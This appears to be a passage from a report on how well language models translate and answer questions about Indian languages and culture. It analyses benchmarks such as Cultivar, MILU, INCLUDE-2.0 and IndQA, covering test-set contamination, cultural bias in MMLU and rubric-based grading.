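4. A person who knew both languages and had lived in the country checked all 200 pairs. This person could accept a pair, edit it or restore the original.
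5. Each model translated the originals and the rewritten sentences into English, and the team subtracted the first score from the second.

The example below is constructed and doesn't come from Cultivar. (The real Hindi sentences are in Devanagari.)

| Setting | Hindi source | English reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *Boston ke mahapaur ne Thanksgiving se pehle do naye pulon ka udghatan kiya.* | The mayor of Boston opened two new bridges before Thanksgiving. |
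| India | *Patna ke mahapaur ne Chhath se pehle do naye pulon ka udghatan kiya.* | The mayor of Patna opened two new bridges before Chhath. |
| Germany | *Munich ke mahapaur ne Oktoberfest se pehle do naye pulon ka udghatan kiya.* | The mayor of Munich opened two new bridges before Oktoberfest. |

The rewritten sentences have to be plausible but not true. To translate the Indian version, a model has to recognise Chhath as a festival. The name is related to the Hindi word for "sixth", so a weak model might write "before the sixth". If a model scores 40 on the 200 originals and 38.5 on the Indian versions, its score drops by 1.5, recorded as a change of −1.5.

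Cultivar has 27 locales, each a combination of language, script and country. Four are set in India, one each in Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Konkani. Hindi also has versions set in the US and Germany, and Chinese has versions set in China, Singapore, the UK and the US. The checkers accepted 70% of GPT-5.5's rewrites unchanged, edited about 28% and restored the original in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Changes by model

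Chen and colleagues tested 32 models with downloadable weights, all small enough to run on two data-centre graphics processors. They scored the output with spBLEU and with chrF, which is chrF++ without the word matching. The rewriting lowered spBLEU by an average of 0.49 points and chrF by 1.10 across the models.

| Model | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | +1.70 | +0.20 |
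| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.42 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| NLLB 1.3B | −0.79 | −1.43 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | −2.28 | −2.21 |
| aya-expanse-8b | −8.87 | −5.84 |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | −9.68 | −6.32 |

The last two models account for the whole average loss in BLEU. Without them, BLEU rises by 0.1 on average and chrF falls by 0.8, so a typical model translated the rewritten sentences about as well as the originals. A small change doesn't mean a model translates well, since SmolLM can barely translate, scoring about 4 BLEU on both sets, and its score changed by only −0.02.

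Scores fell on both metrics for all eight models built or tuned for translation, while BLEU rose for 18 of the 24 general-purpose models. One possible reason is that the general-purpose models' training data covers more of the world and so includes more of the names. Another is that translation models were trained on more text that resembles FLORES.

The order of the models barely changed. In every locale, the ranking on the rewritten sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the ranking on the originals. This is only limited reassurance, because the models range from SmolLM to systems that score above 50 BLEU, and almost any test would keep those apart. The rewriting did matter near the top, where Seed-X led Hy-MT2 30B by 5.7 BLEU points on the originals but trailed it by 0.1 on the rewritten sentences.

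### Changes by country

| Source language and setting | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Konkani, India | +2.05 | −0.06 |
| Telugu, India | +1.14 | −0.27 |
| Hindi, India | +1.00 | −0.76 |
| Bengali, India | +0.96 | −0.38 |
| Hindi, US | +1.38 | +1.36 |
| Hindi, Germany | −0.28 | −1.31 |
| Chinese, US | +0.92 | +1.11 |
| Chinese, UK | −1.03 | −0.52 |
| Chinese, China | −1.51 | −1.06 |
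| Chinese, Singapore | −4.29 | −2.22 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models translate content about the US better than content about other places, regardless of language. The Chinese results support this, as the US version scored 2.4 BLEU points and 2.2 chrF points higher than the version set in China.

The Indian results are less clear. In all four languages, moving the sentences to India raised BLEU and slightly lowered chrF. The US version of the Hindi set beat the Indian version by 2.1 points in chrF but by only 0.4 in BLEU. Someone who looked only at BLEU would conclude that Indian names cause models no trouble. Bengali, Telugu and Konkani have no US version, so the "regardless of language" claim is based on two languages.

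The Hindi result for the US may also be slightly too low. The checker restored the original in 34 of the 200 sentences, compared with seven in the Indian version, probably because many FLORES sentences are already about the US. Those 34 add nothing to the gain, which was probably closer to 1.7 BLEU points on the other 166.

Chen and colleagues don't explain why the two metrics disagree about India, but spelling could be part of the reason. Many Indian names have several accepted spellings in Latin letters, such as Lakshmi and Laxmi, and a correct translation loses points if it uses a different one from the reference. The same problem may explain some of the large drop for Singapore, where many Chinese names follow older dialect spellings. A model might write "Li" for a politician who spells the name "Lee", even when it translates the meaning of the sentence correctly.

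An agency that used the original FLORES sentences to estimate how well a model translates Hindi sentences with Indian names into English would be off by about a point on average. That is small compared with the 14-point chrF++ gap between IndicTrans2's Hindi and Bhojpuri scores. But Cultivar changes little besides the names. The sentences still have the structure of English news and travel writing, and the Hindi keeps any translationese the first translators left in it. Changing the names could make few of them resemble the sentence about the tehsildar and the two bighas of land.

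Cultivar also does not cover translation into Indian languages. A model that interprets *Chhath* correctly might still use an odd Hindi word for a village council.

### Counting errors by hand

Scores can change for reasons unrelated to quality, so Chen and colleagues had a Chinese speaker fluent in English check the output of ten models for mistakes. The check did not cover Singapore.

| Type of error | China | UK | US |
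|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 133 | 171 | 131 |
| Chinese names in Latin letters | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers and units | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| Idioms and customs | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| General errors, such as omissions | 66 | 85 | 62 |
| Total | 277 | 279 | 199 |

The version set in China has 78 more errors than the US version, and 54 of them come from writing Chinese names in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin. These errors suggest trouble with spelling conversion more than ignorance about China. A name like Boston started out in English, so a model translating a Chinese sentence about Boston only has to recover a spelling it has seen many times.

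The comparison between the UK and the US is better evidence of a bias towards American content, since names in both start out in English. The UK version has 80 more errors than the US version, half of them in named entities and another 17 in numbers and units, such as pounds.

However, the advantage of US content comes entirely from the smaller models. The three largest of the ten, all from the Qwen3.5 family, made 27 errors on China, 31 on the UK and 31 on the US. There is no sign of the bias in these counts, but they are too low to rule it out. The study did not test larger commercial models, which may not share the weakness of a model with two billion parameters.

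### One checker per locale

One person checked each locale. The checker for Hindi set in Germany edited 198 of the 200 pairs, while the checker for Filipino edited six. Without a second checker, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.5 writes better about the Philippines or the checker for Filipino was more lenient. Most of the checkers were language-technology researchers who co-wrote the study, so they knew what the test was for.

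GPT-5.5 also wrote the first drafts of the source sentences and the English references. If it tends to pick famous Indian cities and politicians, the Indian versions will be easier to translate than what people in India write. These choices could account for differences of a point or so between countries. The drops of nearly nine and ten points are harder to explain this way, because the same two models fell sharply in most of the languages, regardless of who did the checking.

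### What explains the two large drops

An obvious possible explanation for the drops is contamination, since a model trained on the original sentences would score well on them and lose that advantage once the names changed. Chen and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this by counting words from the original reference that appeared in the translation of the rewritten sentence, such as "Boston" in the translation of the sentence about Patna. The rate was 1.22% for Seed-X and 0.97% for aya-expanse-8b, compared with an average of 0.89%. Seed-X had the highest rate of the 32 models, but the difference was too small to mean much. The researchers concluded that there was no direct evidence of memorised text, though the drops could reflect some overfitting to FLORES, meaning that the models had adapted too closely to this test.

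In the technical report *Seed-X* (2025), ByteDance says that the model's instruction-training data came mainly from human-annotated translations and the public FLORES development set. Cultivar's 200 originals come from the same set. Training on it breaks no rule, since the test set, devtest, is separate, but Seed-X had probably seen many of the originals with their translations. Its score on them therefore can't be compared with the scores of models that hadn't.

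The recalled-word count is also weak evidence against contamination, because Seed-X trained on FLORES and still put the new names in its translations, as any competent translator would. It may have retained the phrasing of the references. In the manual check of the sentences set in China, Seed-X made 21 errors, the same number as Qwen3.5 9B, yet its BLEU score was 4.6 points higher. It also scored 3.4 points above the largest Qwen model, which made nine errors. Since the rewritten references keep the wording around the names, Seed-X probably has an unfair advantage on Cultivar too, and the drop of 9.68 points may understate how far its FLORES score is inflated.

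It is still a capable model. In ByteDance's own human evaluation on a separate set of idioms, slang and other difficult text, it came first for translation from English into seven languages.

The drop for Cohere's aya-expanse-8b is nearly as large, but no comparable statement about its training data explains it.

### Other tests for contamination

The clearest Indian example is Bloomz, an older multilingual model whose developers listed FLORES among its training data. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's BLEU scores for translation from English on FLORES and on two collections of Indian government text and speech.

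| Test | Malayalam | Odia | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The system scored 88 on FLORES when translating into Tamil, which would be extraordinary for any system, but it could not translate ordinary sentences into Tamil at all. Its score therefore reflected only memorization of the FLORES sentences.

Tan and colleagues also found that Bloomz's memorization was tied to the target text, since the model often reproduced the Tamil reference even when the source was a rough machine-made version of the original sentence. To see how memorization affects other language pairs, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES sentences in ten languages, each paired with English. Its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points in translation directions it had never trained on, while its COMET scores fell in almost every direction.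 A developer who trains on FLORES for English to Tamil can therefore also inflate the score for Hindi to Tamil, and may make the translations worse.

An earlier study also replaced names, as Cultivar does, but it scored the new translations against the old references. Any model that translated the new names correctly lost points, and Llama, the supposedly clean model, lost about ten points when the study replaced every name. Cultivar avoids this problem by rewriting the references too.

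The evidence conflicts for models with undisclosed training data. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) tested whether models assign a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should show no such difference. All seven models they tested assigned a higher probability to the published order of FLORES.

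The test only works if the sentence order is arbitrary, and in FLORES it isn't. Sentences from the same article follow one another, so the published order is more coherent than a shuffled one, and a model could assign it a higher probability without having seen FLORES. Even if the result is correct, it shows only that the data was in the training data, not how much it raised any score, as Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge.

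Two years later, a team that included one of the same researchers got nearly the opposite result with another method. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) had a large model paraphrase each test item nine times and checked whether seven other models handled the original better than the paraphrases. For FLORES, the test flagged 15 of 1,252 model-language combinations (1.2%). It flagged aya-expanse-8b in only two of 204 languages.

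This is weak evidence that the models are uncontaminated. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, a well-calibrated test should flag about 5% of the combinations by chance, or about 63. Flagging only 15 suggests that the method is insensitive on FLORES, perhaps because machine-written paraphrases are easier for models to predict than human translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that paraphrases are less reliable in low-resource languages, so a low rate in those languages may reflect a weaker test rather than less contamination.

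A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how much leaked test items can inflate scores. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on text from which they had removed the test items, then continued training with translation test items mixed in. When the added items included both source and reference, BLEU rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about nine for the smaller one. Including only one side had small and inconsistent effects.

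That last finding matters for FLORES because its English sentences come from public websites. Kocyigit and colleagues searched their training text for test items and had to discard 900 of 3,036 FLORES items (30%) across three languages, compared with 7% of items from a WMT news test. Most of the matches were probably the English originals, since the three languages share them. Almost any model trained on web text will have some of those sentences in its training data, but the evidence suggests this does much less harm than training on the translated pairs, as the developers of Bloomz and Seed-X did.

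The leaks also affected languages unevenly. In languages that were almost absent from the training data, such as Wolof, adding the test items had no measurable effect. Among languages with enough training text, scores were inflated more where the model's translations had been weaker. If the same holds for Indian languages, the FLORES scores most at risk of inflation are those for languages such as Odia and Assamese, which models have seen often enough to memorise test items but still translate less well than Hindi.

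## Exam questions, translated or taken from the region

A model can translate a sentence about Chhath correctly even if it can't answer questions about what people do at the festival. To test models' knowledge, researchers mostly use multiple-choice exam questions, either translated from an English exam or taken from exams that people in the region sit.

A model can get such a question wrong because it lacks comprehension of the language or knowledge of the region. Its knowledge may also be limited to the part of the region's culture that English sources describe. The invented questions below test each kind of knowledge.

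| What it tests | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | *"Ladka" ka bahuvachan kya hai?* ("What is the plural of *ladka*, 'boy'?") | *Ladke* |
| India | Which river flows past Patna? | The Ganges |
| India, as people describe it in Hindi | *Chhath mein kharna ki shaam vrati kya khate hain?* ("What do people keeping the Chhath fast eat on the evening of kharna?") | Rice pudding made with jaggery, and flatbread |

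Any English atlas gives the river. Descriptions of the kharna meal are probably much more common in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Maithili than in English.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) sort exam questions in a similar way. Some have the same answer everywhere, such as a physics problem. Others have answers that vary by country, such as the voting age. The rest are about one region, and the researchers divide these by whether major English sources document the fact or only local ones do. Each question also has an English translation. A model that fails a question in Hindi but answers it correctly in English probably has trouble with Hindi, while one that fails both versions probably lacks the fact.

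### Translated exams

Most translated exams start from MMLU, an English test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history. OpenAI's MMMLU translates it into 14 languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Romanou and colleagues list MMMLU as machine-translated, but *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) attributes the work to professional translators, citing OpenAI's documentation.

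KJ, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built *IndicMMLU-Pro* more cheaply, using IndicTrans2 to translate MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, into nine Indian languages. To check the translations, they had the same model translate them back into English and compared the results with the original questions. The chrF++ scores were 78 for Hindi and Gujarati and 74 for Tamil, far above the threshold of 50. Thirteen volunteers also rated a total of 1,000 translations in each language.

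One published Tamil example shows how a bad question can pass screening. The English question is about the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck. The Tamil version uses *karupporul*, a word for the theme of a story, and the back-translation refers to the bone's "thematic appearance". KJ and colleagues present this as a case where the core meaning survives, but a Tamil-speaking medical student would have to guess what the question meant. Back-translation can also hide mistakes. If IndicTrans2 translates an English term into the wrong Tamil word and then translates that word back into the same English term, the question gets a perfect score.

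GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, scored 45% in Hindi and 38% in Tamil. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the model's weaker Tamil and how much from questions like the one about the hyoid bone. Most of the smaller models scored 10% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

Singh and colleagues ran MMLU through Google Translate, then paid professionals to correct the output in Hindi, Arabic, French and Spanish. The professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, or 38.5% of the total. Some of those edits were probably matters of taste, but the figure is still a reason to distrust sets that nobody has edited. Professional correction is slower than back-translation and much more likely to catch a word like *karupporul*. The corrected questions probably keep some translationese, like the corrected Norwegian FLORES sentences.

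Translating an exam question into Hindi, however well, doesn't change its subject. One MMLU item is about the principle the US Supreme Court established in Marbury v. Madison, and a fluent Hindi version still tests American constitutional law. *IndicGenBench*, also built by human translation, acknowledges that it may therefore miss some India-specific names.

An advantage of translated exams is that every language gets the same questions. If a model answers the Marbury question correctly in English but not in Hindi, the cause must be its Hindi ability or the translation, since its training evidently covered the case.

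### How much of MMLU is about the West

Singh and colleagues found that 28% of MMLU questions need culturally specific knowledge. They drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 professional and volunteer annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a place or a dialect of English. At least three people judged each question. A label counted if at least half of them chose it, and 792 questions received at least one label.

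North America is the subject of 64.5% of the questions that need knowledge of a place, and Europe is the subject of 20.4%. Among the questions that need cultural knowledge, 86.5% concern Western culture, and about three-quarters of these are about the United States. South Asian culture accounts for 4% of the cultural questions, or at most about 14 of the 2,850 questions.

The 28% is an average over subjects, because each subject contributed 50 questions regardless of its size. The share of all MMLU questions may be higher, since every sampled question in Moral Scenarios, one of the largest subjects, received a label because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. But the label is broad enough to cover more than 80% of the philosophy questions, even though philosophy students in Delhi also have to read philosophers such as Kant.

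To see how an average can hide a weakness, suppose a model answers 92% of the other questions correctly and 70% of the culture-specific ones. Its overall score is

0.72 × 92 + 0.28 × 70 = 66.2 + 19.6 = 85.8%.

A leaderboard would show 86% both for this model, whose scores on the two parts differ by 22 points, and for a model that scored 86% on each part.

The 70% in this example mostly measures knowledge of the United States and Europe. So few of the questions are about India that a model that knew everything about the country would hardly score higher. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately. The culturally neutral part is more useful to an Indian agency because it shows whether a model can handle science and mathematics in Hindi.

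Real models did not show this gap on the full set. They scored higher on the culture-specific questions, which come mainly from the humanities and social sciences, than on the neutral ones, which include much science and medicine. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, tested only with open models, the culture-specific scores were lower. Having equal numbers of each kind wouldn't by itself reverse the averages, so the smaller set probably has a different mix of subjects.

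Singh and colleagues also compared 14 models' rankings on each part with their rankings on all 2,850 questions. There were on average 5.7 changes of rank per language on the culture-specific part and 3.4 on the neutral part, which they take as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings. But neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the neutral ranking would be closer to the overall one even if culture had no effect. The culture-specific part is also smaller, so its scores are noisier. Some distortion from cultural content is plausible, but this comparison exaggerates it.

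### Exams from the region

The alternative to translating exam questions is to use ones that local exam boards wrote for local candidates. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects school, university, professional and licensing exams, including driving tests, from 52 countries. INCLUDE-2.0 extends the collection to 86 countries.

Three other sets draw on Indian exams. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) contains questions on 41 subjects from more than 1,500 national and state exams. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the language papers of UGC-NET, a national exam for people who want to teach at a university or start a PhD.

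| Test | Questions | Languages | Best average in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | 197,243 | 44 | 79% (GPT-4o, on a sample) |
| MILU | 79,617 | 10 Indian languages and English | 75% (GPT-4o) |
| BhashaBench V1 | 74,166 | Hindi and English | 67% (Qwen3 235B) |
| IndicParam | 13,207 | 11 low-resource languages | 58% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | Over 220,000 | 91, including 14 Indian languages | 80% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

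MMLU includes a question about Marbury v. Madison, whereas MILU includes one about which decision by the government of Maharashtra on 24 November 2001 had a far-reaching effect on education.

#### Local subjects

In INCLUDE, GPT-4o scored higher on general history exams than on regional history exams in every language that had both, except Telugu. This is fairly good evidence that models lack local knowledge, because both kinds of exam cover the same academic field, although the regional exams may be harder for everyone. GPT-4o also did poorly on professional certification exams, averaging 69%. In Greek, it scored 54% on medical licensing questions, compared with 71% overall.

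Verma and colleagues found a similar pattern in MILU. Open models did worse on arts and humanities, social sciences, and law and governance than on science and technology. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 82% in English to 70% in Odia and Tamil, with 79% in Hindi. Models adapted to a single Indian language mostly scored between 23% and 32%, on a test where random guessing would score 25%.

MILU is less regional than its name and size suggest in languages where most of its questions are translated. Verma and colleagues wanted at least 100 questions per subject in each language, and where they had too few, they used GPT-4o to translate questions from English-language Indian exams. Translations make up 25% of the whole set. The share is 83% in Punjabi, 78% in Malayalam and 69% in Odia, but less than 1% in Hindi. A Punjabi score on MILU is therefore mostly a score on machine-translated questions.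 These questions are about India, but they include few of the questions on Punjab that a Punjabi-language state exam would have. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in these languages because it was tested on its own translations.

#### Professional fields

BhashaBench V1 is the closest of these tests to the work of a farm adviser or legal clerk. The two models below had the highest overall averages.

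| Field | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Hindi | Qwen3 235B, English | Qwen3 235B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 78.8 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 68.6 |
| Agriculture | 75.3 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 64.1 |
| Finance | 57.3 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| Ayurveda | 62.8 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 54.8 |

Both models scored 5 to 12 points lower in Hindi than in English. Devane and colleagues present this as a language gap, which probably explains some of the difference. The set has 52,494 questions in English and only 21,672 in Hindi, so the two can't match question for question, and the Hindi papers may also be harder or cover different topics.

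The finance scores are also easy to misread, because a high score doesn't show that a model knows the rules for an Indian farm loan. The two largest of the 30 finance subfields are problem solving and mathematics for finance. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71% in finance, 16 points above GPT-4o, and Devane and colleagues attribute this to its mathematical ability.

Within the four fields, models did badly on seed science, human rights and Panchakarma, a set of Ayurvedic cleansing treatments. The correct answer to an Ayurveda question is the one in the curriculum, whether or not the treatment works. A good score is useful to a student of Ayurveda, but it doesn't mean that a model gives sound medical advice.

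#### Smaller languages

IndicParam covers eleven languages. Four of them, Bodo, Konkani, Santali and Rajasthani, are in neither MILU nor INCLUDE-2.0. The others are Dogri, Maithili, Sanskrit, Nepali, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The questions come from exam papers set between 2012 and 2018, and native speakers corrected the scanned text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was well ahead of GPT-5, which averaged 45%. Bodo was the hardest language. Gemini scored 48% on it, GPT-5 32% and Claude Haiku 4.5 28%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered hardly any of the Bodo questions from knowledge.

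IndicParam's scores are better evidence that models don't know the literature of these languages than that they can't use the languages, for example to hold a conversation. Maheshwari and colleagues labelled most of the questions as tests of knowledge, and the exam papers cover literature and linguistics at graduate level. Most Bodo speakers would probably fail the Bodo papers too. Questions about the language itself make up from under 1% of the Gujarati set to 28% of the Rajasthani set, and Gemini did better on those (70%) than on the knowledge questions (58%).

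Maheshwari and colleagues allowed the open models 50 tokens per answer, which may have lowered some scores. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens to 512 on INCLUDE, its average rose by 3 points and its Malayalam score by 13, because in some languages the model explained the question before choosing an option. Readers could therefore mistake the effect of a short token limit for a lack of knowledge.

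### Scores of 2026 models

GPT-4o, which scored 75% on MILU, dates from 2024. INCLUDE-2.0, published in November 2026, has results for much newer models. The table gives average accuracy across languages, with questions in the original language unless otherwise noted.

| Model | All questions | Regional facts documented in English | Regional facts mainly in local sources | The same local facts, asked in English |
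|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 |

Every model did worse on facts found mainly in local sources. The gap was 11 points for Gemini and 23 for Gemma, an open model. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into types, which adds some error. Two people who labelled 100 questions agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 matched them on 68 of those 76. This agreement is high enough to trust gaps this large.

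All four models did better on the local facts in the original language than in English, possibly because a model recalls a fact more easily in the language it learned it in. Translation could also be the cause, since GPT-5.5 translated the questions and not all of the translations were checked. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the set, with 28,000 questions, and its questions often make no sense in English. For instance, *ladke* and *ladkon*, two plural forms of *ladka*, would both become "boys".

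Questions with the same answer everywhere show roughly how much translation alone lowers accuracy. On these, switching to English lowered Gemini's score by 5.6 points, GPT-5.5's by 2.7 and Claude's by 1.0. Subtracting these losses from the drops on local facts leaves 5 to 6 points for each model. Some of that remainder may come from recall that depends on the language, but it is an upper estimate of that effect because names of dishes and rituals are also harder to translate than physics.

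In 2024 and 2025, researchers mostly reported that models did better in English than in Indian languages. On INCLUDE-2.0, most open models still do better when a question is in English, but the leading commercial models no longer do, at least on average.

#### Saturation

OpenAI described MMMLU as saturated in 2025, when it introduced IndQA, a test of Indian knowledge with open-ended questions. The regional exams vary in how close they are to saturation. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92% on the Gujarati questions in INCLUDE-2.0, 87% on the Malayalam and 84% on the Telugu. The Gujarati part has only 321 questions, and a few wrong answer keys could account for much of the remaining 8%, so it will soon be useless for comparing the best models. Models still have room to improve on INCLUDE-2.0 as a whole, partly because it covers 32 African languages and models do very badly in some of them.

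MILU probably has little room left for improvement in English and Hindi, where GPT-4o already scored near 80% in 2024. The low scores on BhashaBench V1 and IndicParam come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence that either test is still hard. Scores on IndicParam started much lower, so it is more likely to separate current models.

INCLUDE-2.0 has twice as many languages as INCLUDE, and the added ones are mostly harder. Gemini's 80% on INCLUDE-2.0 and GPT-4o's 79% on INCLUDE therefore don't show that models made no progress in two years.

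A low score can also come from a bad test. On the 245 Maithili questions in INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37% and Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller and older model, scored 47%. Gemma is unlikely to be better at Maithili. Faulty answer keys or badly extracted text are more plausible explanations, so a Maithili speaker should check the questions before anyone uses the result.

The same doubt applies to questions that no model seems able to answer. Romanou and colleagues looked for regional questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. These make up 14% of regional questions overall, but 34% in Ghana and 30% in Nigeria. India isn't among the 18 countries they list. In about half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian cases, the models scored significantly below chance, so they tended to choose the same wrong option. The models may have learned the same error, or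 the answer key may be wrong.

### Limits of exam questions

Exams test what officials think candidates should know. MILU includes a question on how much money small farmers get under PM-KISAN, a government income scheme. A farmer might well ask that too, but is more likely to ask why a payment hasn't arrived, and no exam board sets that question. State exams are still closer to Indian life than MMLU is, and an official exam is a sensible test for an agency that wants to know whether a model gets official rules right.

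It is a worse test for disputed subjects. Some questions in INCLUDE-2.0 ask about contested history, religion or politics, and only the exam board's answer counts as correct. Romanou and colleagues warn that this scoring rewards models for following the official view and penalizes them for following a minority view. Multiple-choice questions also can't give a model credit for explaining that people disagree.

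Multiple-choice scores overstate how much a model knows. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4o's 74.7% on MILU would then mean it knew 66% of the answers. If it can rule out two wrong options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the score is k + (1 − k)/2, and GPT-4o may have known only 49%. Users don't give a chatbot four options, so these lower figures are closer to what they would experience.

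Past papers are also online, often with the answers. Verma and colleagues collected MILU from websites that publish old exams, and IndicParam's papers and answer keys come from the official UGC-NET site. Romanou and colleagues describe 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 as new and unpublished, but the source exams may have been on the web for years. Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaked pairs of source texts and reference translations inflated translation scores, and a question followed by its answer resembles such a pair. Contamination could therefore be a serious problem in these exams, though its extent is unknown.

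Using new exams would reduce this problem with little effort. UGC-NET takes place twice a year, so researchers could test each new model on papers that candidates sat after its training ended. They could also estimate contamination by comparing the model's scores on old and new papers, as long as the papers were equally hard.

The hardest limitation to fix is that each language has its own questions, as in WMT's native news tests. FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training models, has about 1.5 billion words of Marathi and 0.6 million of Dogri, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56% in Marathi and 54% in Dogri on IndicParam. The model is unlikely to know the two languages almost equally well, so the Marathi questions may have been harder. Romanou and colleagues advise against comparing languages or countries on INCLUDE-2.0 for this reason.

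INCLUDE-2.0 offers a partial solution by asking each regional question in English as well. This shows whether a model answers the same Marathi question better in Marathi or in English, but not whether it serves Marathi speakers worse than Dogri speakers. To measure that, researchers would need to translate Indian questions into every Indian language and have speakers check each version. MILU's Punjabi section already comes close to this, but without the checks by speakers.

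## IndQA and grading by experts' criteria

To tell a farmer why a PM-KISAN payment hasn't arrived, a chatbot has to recall the rules, decide which ones apply and explain them in clear Hindi without adding anything false. An open-ended question can test all of this, while a multiple-choice question mostly tests whether a model recognises the right answer. The two formats can give quite different results. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) cites a medical study in which models that did very well on exam-style questions did significantly worse on the same cases in open-ended conversations with patients.

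Open answers are harder to score. Two good replies to the farmer may share few words, so comparing them with a reference by BLEU or chrF++ would be almost useless. A common solution is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria like the marking scheme for an exam essay. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a rubric-graded test of Indian culture and everyday life.

### From an answer to a percentage

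For each IndQA question, experts wrote a prompt, an English translation, an ideal answer and a set of criteria for what an answer should include or avoid. More important criteria are worth more points. A model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

The example below is constructed and doesn't come from IndQA. The question is *Chhath kar rahi meri dost ne mujhe kharna ki shaam ghar bulaya hai. Kya le jaun, aur kin baton ka dhyan rakhun?* ("A friend who is keeping the Chhath fast has invited me home on the evening of kharna. What should I bring, and what should I be careful about?")

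Suppose a model replies that the friend will fast all day and eat after the evening worship, and that guests should wait until then to eat. It suggests bringing a cooked dish. It also says that everyone will go to the river that evening to make offerings to the setting sun, but this happens a day later.

| Criterion | Points available | Judge's decision | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the friend fasts all day and eats after the evening worship | 4 | Met | 4 |
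| Tells the guest to eat only after the friend has eaten | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Suggests fruit and advises against food cooked elsewhere | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Advises keeping quiet while the friend eats | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Avoids placing the river offering on this evening | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 7 |

The answer scores 7/15, or 47%, although a guest who followed it would bring the wrong food and expect a trip to the river. An average of 47% over many questions doesn't show whether the answers were all half right or a mixture of excellent and worthless ones, a difference users would notice.

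The weights are a matter of judgement. If every criterion counted equally, the same answer would score 40%. A single mistake by the judge can change the score more than reweighting does. If the judge accepted the cooked dish as a suitable gift, the score would rise to 10/15, or 67%.

Rubrics can also favour long answers, because an answer that covers more points usually meets more of the criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues saw this on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Further training raised one open model's score from 39.4% to 49.3%, but only from 35.7% to 40.3% after they adjusted for length, so about half of the gain seems to have come from longer answers. Criteria about what to avoid can offset this, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of IndQA's criteria are of that kind.

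### Languages and subjects

IndQA has 2,278 questions, which 261 experts from across India wrote and reviewed. The questions cover ten domains:

- architecture and design
- arts and culture
- everyday life
- food and cuisine
- history
- law and ethics
- literature and linguistics
- media and entertainment
- religion and spirituality
- sports and recreation

The 12 language varieties are Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Hinglish, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. OpenAI added Hinglish because it is common in conversation. Experts wrote each question in the variety it tests, so IndQA avoids the translationese in tests such as IN22.

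Apart from English and Hinglish, IndQA covers ten of the 22 scheduled languages, two fewer than NTREX. It leaves out Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali, Sindhi and Urdu. In the 2011 census, these twelve languages had about 108 million first-language speakers, or 9% of the total for scheduled languages. Nearly half of those 108 million spoke Urdu. OpenAI may have had trouble finding experts in ten fields who write Bodo or Dogri. That would be a less convincing reason for omitting Urdu, which has more first-language speakers in India than Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi.

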